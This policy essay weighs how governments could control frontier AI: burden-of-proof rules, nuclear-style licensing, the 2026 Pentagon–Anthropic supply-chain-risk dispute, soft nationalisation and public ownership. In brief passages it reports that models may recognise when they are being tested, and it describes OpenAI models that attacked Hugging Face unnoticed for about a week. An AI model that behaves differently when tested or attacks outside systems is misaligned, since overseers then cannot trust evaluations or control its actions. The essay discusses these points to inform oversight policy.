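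Aviation regulators also accept evidence that falls short of proof by testing. They expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the backups for each one. Such calculations don't work well for software, so regulators examine how carefully the company specified, wrote and checked it. Regulators therefore approve airliners through a mixture of procedure and burden of proof.

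The comparison with flight software and drugs shows that a burden of proof need not amount to a ban, but safety is harder to prove for AI in two ways. Engineers can trace each part of flight software to a requirement, which nobody can do with a model's weights. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Patients know they are in a clinical trial, so researchers hide from them who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Developers have no equally dependable way to hide a test from a model.

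Regulators can borrow the practice of gradual exposure from medicine. Suppose a developer gives a model to selected customers, who use it a million times a day for 30 days without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below one in ten million, which would allow at most 100 failures a day at a billion uses a day. That is a far better guarantee than 10,000 laboratory tests provide, and test awareness is much less of a problem because the evidence comes from real work. The guarantee holds only if later users resemble the first ones and somebody notices the failures. Gradual exposure also offers no protection against a harm so large that it must not happen even once, and unlike patients in a trial, the people it might hurt have not agreed to take part.

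A workable burden of proof would therefore depend on whether a mistake can be corrected. For a small release on its own servers, a developer could meet the burden with a safety case that combined tests, an estimate of the effect of test awareness, monitoring and a plan for withdrawing the model. The law could require much more before the developer published the weights or let the model work unsupervised on its successor. Under this standard, Anthropic could probably have justified giving Mythos 5.2 to selected organisations in November 2026, but publishing the weights would have been much harder to justify.

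## When the state takes control instead: nationalisation and the steps towards it

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its core assets. The United States started its nuclear industry under state ownership and later licensed private companies to join it, so it has already replaced ownership with rules for one dangerous technology.

### From a monopoly to licensed reactors

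The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Contractors still did much of the work, including General Electric, which ran the government-owned plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State.

By 1954 the government monopoly was harder to justify. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, so secrecy protected less than Congress had hoped, and engineers expected reactors to generate electricity soon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under a licence from the commission. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so in 1957 Congress capped the companies'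 liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurance covered.

Licensing was workable partly because inspectors could weigh dangerous material such as plutonium and compare the result with the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb. A model's weights are much harder to keep track of. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief can also copy it and leave the original in place. Officials can count chips, however, so the closest AI equivalent of the 1954 arrangement might be for the state to own the largest data centres and lease time on them to developers.

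Engineers also understood the physics. Before building a reactor, they could calculate whether it would sustain a chain reaction and how quickly the control rods would stop it. They knew much less about severe accidents, but they had a theory to compare with their instrument readings. AI developers have no comparable theory because their models are opaque.

Resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, arrived only in 1978. They therefore cannot explain the change of 1954, but they probably helped private ownership survive the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI law could copy resident inspection sooner than any other part of nuclear regulation, and the draft SAFE AI Act would do so. An evaluator at an AI company could read the records but would have few agreed limits to compare them with, whereas a nuclear inspector can compare a pressure reading with a limit in the plant's licence.

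### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to change how Anthropic controlled its model, Claude, without owning the company and without any law on AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI made possible.

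On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and it lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. President Biden had used it more mildly, as the basis for the reporting rules in his 2023 order on AI. No court appears to have decided whether the Act can force a company to drop its terms of use. The regulations under the Act let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, though a court might have disagreed.

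Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage or spy on its computer systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

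| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

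In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. By then the technical case against the company had weakened, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority emphasised what happens before installation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in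 *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under this reading a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors".

The words "any person" give the majority's reading some support, but that reading is broad. Leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is equally true of the models made by Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon could therefore make much the same case against any of those companies if it had a dispute with them.

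Under the two rulings, Anthropic remains shut out of defence work but can do other business with defence contractors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other suppliers. Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and stops several agencies from carrying out the president's ban, though they may still end contracts by lawful means. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree.

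Under a general rule, every company knows in advance what it must do. The Pentagon's designation applied to one company, after a private negotiation, and set no standard that a competitor could follow. The government used this power to remove safety restrictions rather than add them. The designation was also a far heavier sanction than the state AI laws provide. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

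Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says in its response to the California ruling that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop a caterer or an airline with a military contract from using Claude in its own offices.

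### Control without ownership

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted "soft nationalization", in which the US government would gradually gain control of frontier developers while leaving them in private hands. They listed 13 groups of levers, including closer monitoring, limits on customers, vetting of staff, secrecy rules for research, control over how a company uses its chips, and government shareholdings. They expected officials to combine whichever levers met their needs as worries about national security grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They thought full ownership unlikely, partly because some leading laboratories belong to companies such as Google, whose other products depend on them.

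Events have mostly fitted this prediction. By the end of 2026 the government had tested models before release, used export controls against Anthropic and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, all without owning either company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that summer, describes an escalation from reporting and testing to conditions on access and release, and then to classified development and government claims on a company's computing capacity. It predicts formal seizure only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. Critics of Cheng and Katzke's view argue that a government frightened enough by superintelligence would overcome the legal and financial obstacles. They may be right, but officials who already controlled the decisions they cared about would gain less from owning the company.

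Mild forms of soft nationalisation are hard to distinguish from regulation. If a yearly audit counts, then banks and drug companies are softly nationalised too, and the term is of little use. A more useful test is whether officials forbid things or direct them. A regulator who blocks a dangerous release still lets the company decide what to build next, whereas an official who chooses which customers receive a model, or which projects get the chips, is doing a manager's job. By this test, the government was managing OpenAI's product when it approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. An evaluator inside a company would be an inspector if researchers could keep working while the evaluator watched, and a manager if they needed approval for every experiment.

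The size of a government's shareholding is a poor guide to its control over a company. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the Trump administration acquired stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies in about a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. If those shares carried no votes, they would give the government less control than a single golden share with a veto over training runs.

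### What ownership would add

Regulators may need a company's records to prove that a law lets them demand those records. State ownership would solve this problem, because an official who controlled the company on the public's behalf could read its logs, see its unreleased models and learn how it used them without that proof. The official could also stop a test or a training run the same day. California's emergency office receives a quarterly summary but has none of these powers.

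If the state owned every American frontier developer, it could also end the commercial race between them, so that none would lose customers to another by taking longer over security.

But Congress could obtain much of this by statute. It could give inspectors permanent access to records, let officials halt dangerous work and set the same limits for every company. Ownership mainly adds a change of motive. A private company under strict rules still profits from finding a gap in them, and it knows more than its inspectors about where the gaps are. The case for ownership is therefore strongest for work that inspectors find hard to observe, such as automated AI research.

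Owning the models would not help anyone understand them. OpenAI owned the models that attacked Hugging Face and had the models' logs, but it took about a week to realise what the models had done. Officials who took over the company would inherit the same logs and monitoring systems, and probably most of the same staff. The officials might run fewer risky tests, but they would still have to judge the models by tests that the models may recognise as tests.

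A government also has its own motives. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. The public found out in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe, and Congress split the agency in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. A state-owned AI developer would likewise need an independent regulator with enough authority to inspect secret military projects, so rules on permitted activities would still be necessary.

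Nationalising American developers would also give Washington no control over foreign ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years after Congress created the government's nuclear monopoly, with help from spies who had worked on the American project. Chinese companies already publish the weights of capable models. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing could respond to closer ties between Washington and the American laboratories by tightening its hold on Chinese ones. Beijing can steer its companies through filing rules, procurement and the supply of chips, and it has reason to avoid a takeover that might drive away researchers. Nationalisation in America could therefore replace a race between companies with one between governments, which have larger budgets and may keep more of their work secret.

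### The case for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the state to take them over and separate their research from the computers that run their models. The research would go to national laboratories under congressional oversight, and the computers would become something like an electricity or water utility. Public managers could limit training according to its costs and benefits, and would have no advertisers or shareholders to please. Executives would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would have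 to accept civil service pay or leave.

Waiting for the companies to fail would make a takeover much cheaper. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and a president cannot seize a company without legal authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had lacked that authority when he took over the steel mills during the Korean War. In mid-2026, investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both at that price would cost about ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees. Anthropic's high revenue in the third quarter does not guarantee a profit, but it suggests that the failure Schneier and Sanders set as a condition for a takeover was still a long way off.

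Schneier and Sanders are mainly concerned with public benefit, and they dismiss artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal. Their reasoning is less helpful to someone who wants nationalisation to protect against catastrophe. If free models are only a few months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, owning both companies would give the state control of the most dangerous abilities for only a few months.

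The safety argument depends on different assumptions, namely that the leading models are well ahead of anything published, that a theft or loss of control could kill millions of people, and that inspectors cannot keep up with research inside the companies. Under those conditions, a government that could forgo the revenue would have an advantage, because it could keep a model in a secure laboratory for a year while researchers studied it, whereas a private company that did the same might run out of money. This argument has some support in Congress, and The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization". But the argument also depends on the government choosing to wait, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer restrictions and set a deadline three days away.

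### The case against it

R Street predicts that political decisions would replace competition and that companies would focus on pleasing officials. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American air routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board, concluded that it protected airlines at passengers' expense, and he helped to abolish it. Someone who believes that AI is improving dangerously fast may not mind if state ownership slows it down. The warning about favouritism is harder to dismiss, because a state laboratory could waste money and neglect safety at the same time, with no competitor to show that it could do better.

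R Street prefers taxes and rules that apply to everyone. It also worries about freedom of speech, since people increasingly get information from AI models. Greg Lukianoff, who leads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". David Sacks, whom R Street describes as President Trump's AI czar, has warned conservatives about "Central Government AI" with power over both information and behaviour. Both men worry about what a government might do with models that work as intended, so better safety research would not address their concerns.

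Private ownership concentrates power too, and nobody elected the executives of OpenAI or Anthropic. But voters, courts and competitors can restrain a company more easily than they can restrain a government that owns the technology and can classify its work. Congress could reduce the danger by dividing control between several laboratories, keeping them under civilian control and giving an independent body the right to publish what it finds. Congress tried something similar in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission, but the commission spent much of its first decade building weapons.

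In 2026 Anthropic could refuse two uses of its model, explain its reasons in public and take the Pentagon to court. If the managers of a state laboratory refused the same uses, they would probably lose their jobs, and the public might never find out why if the work was classified.
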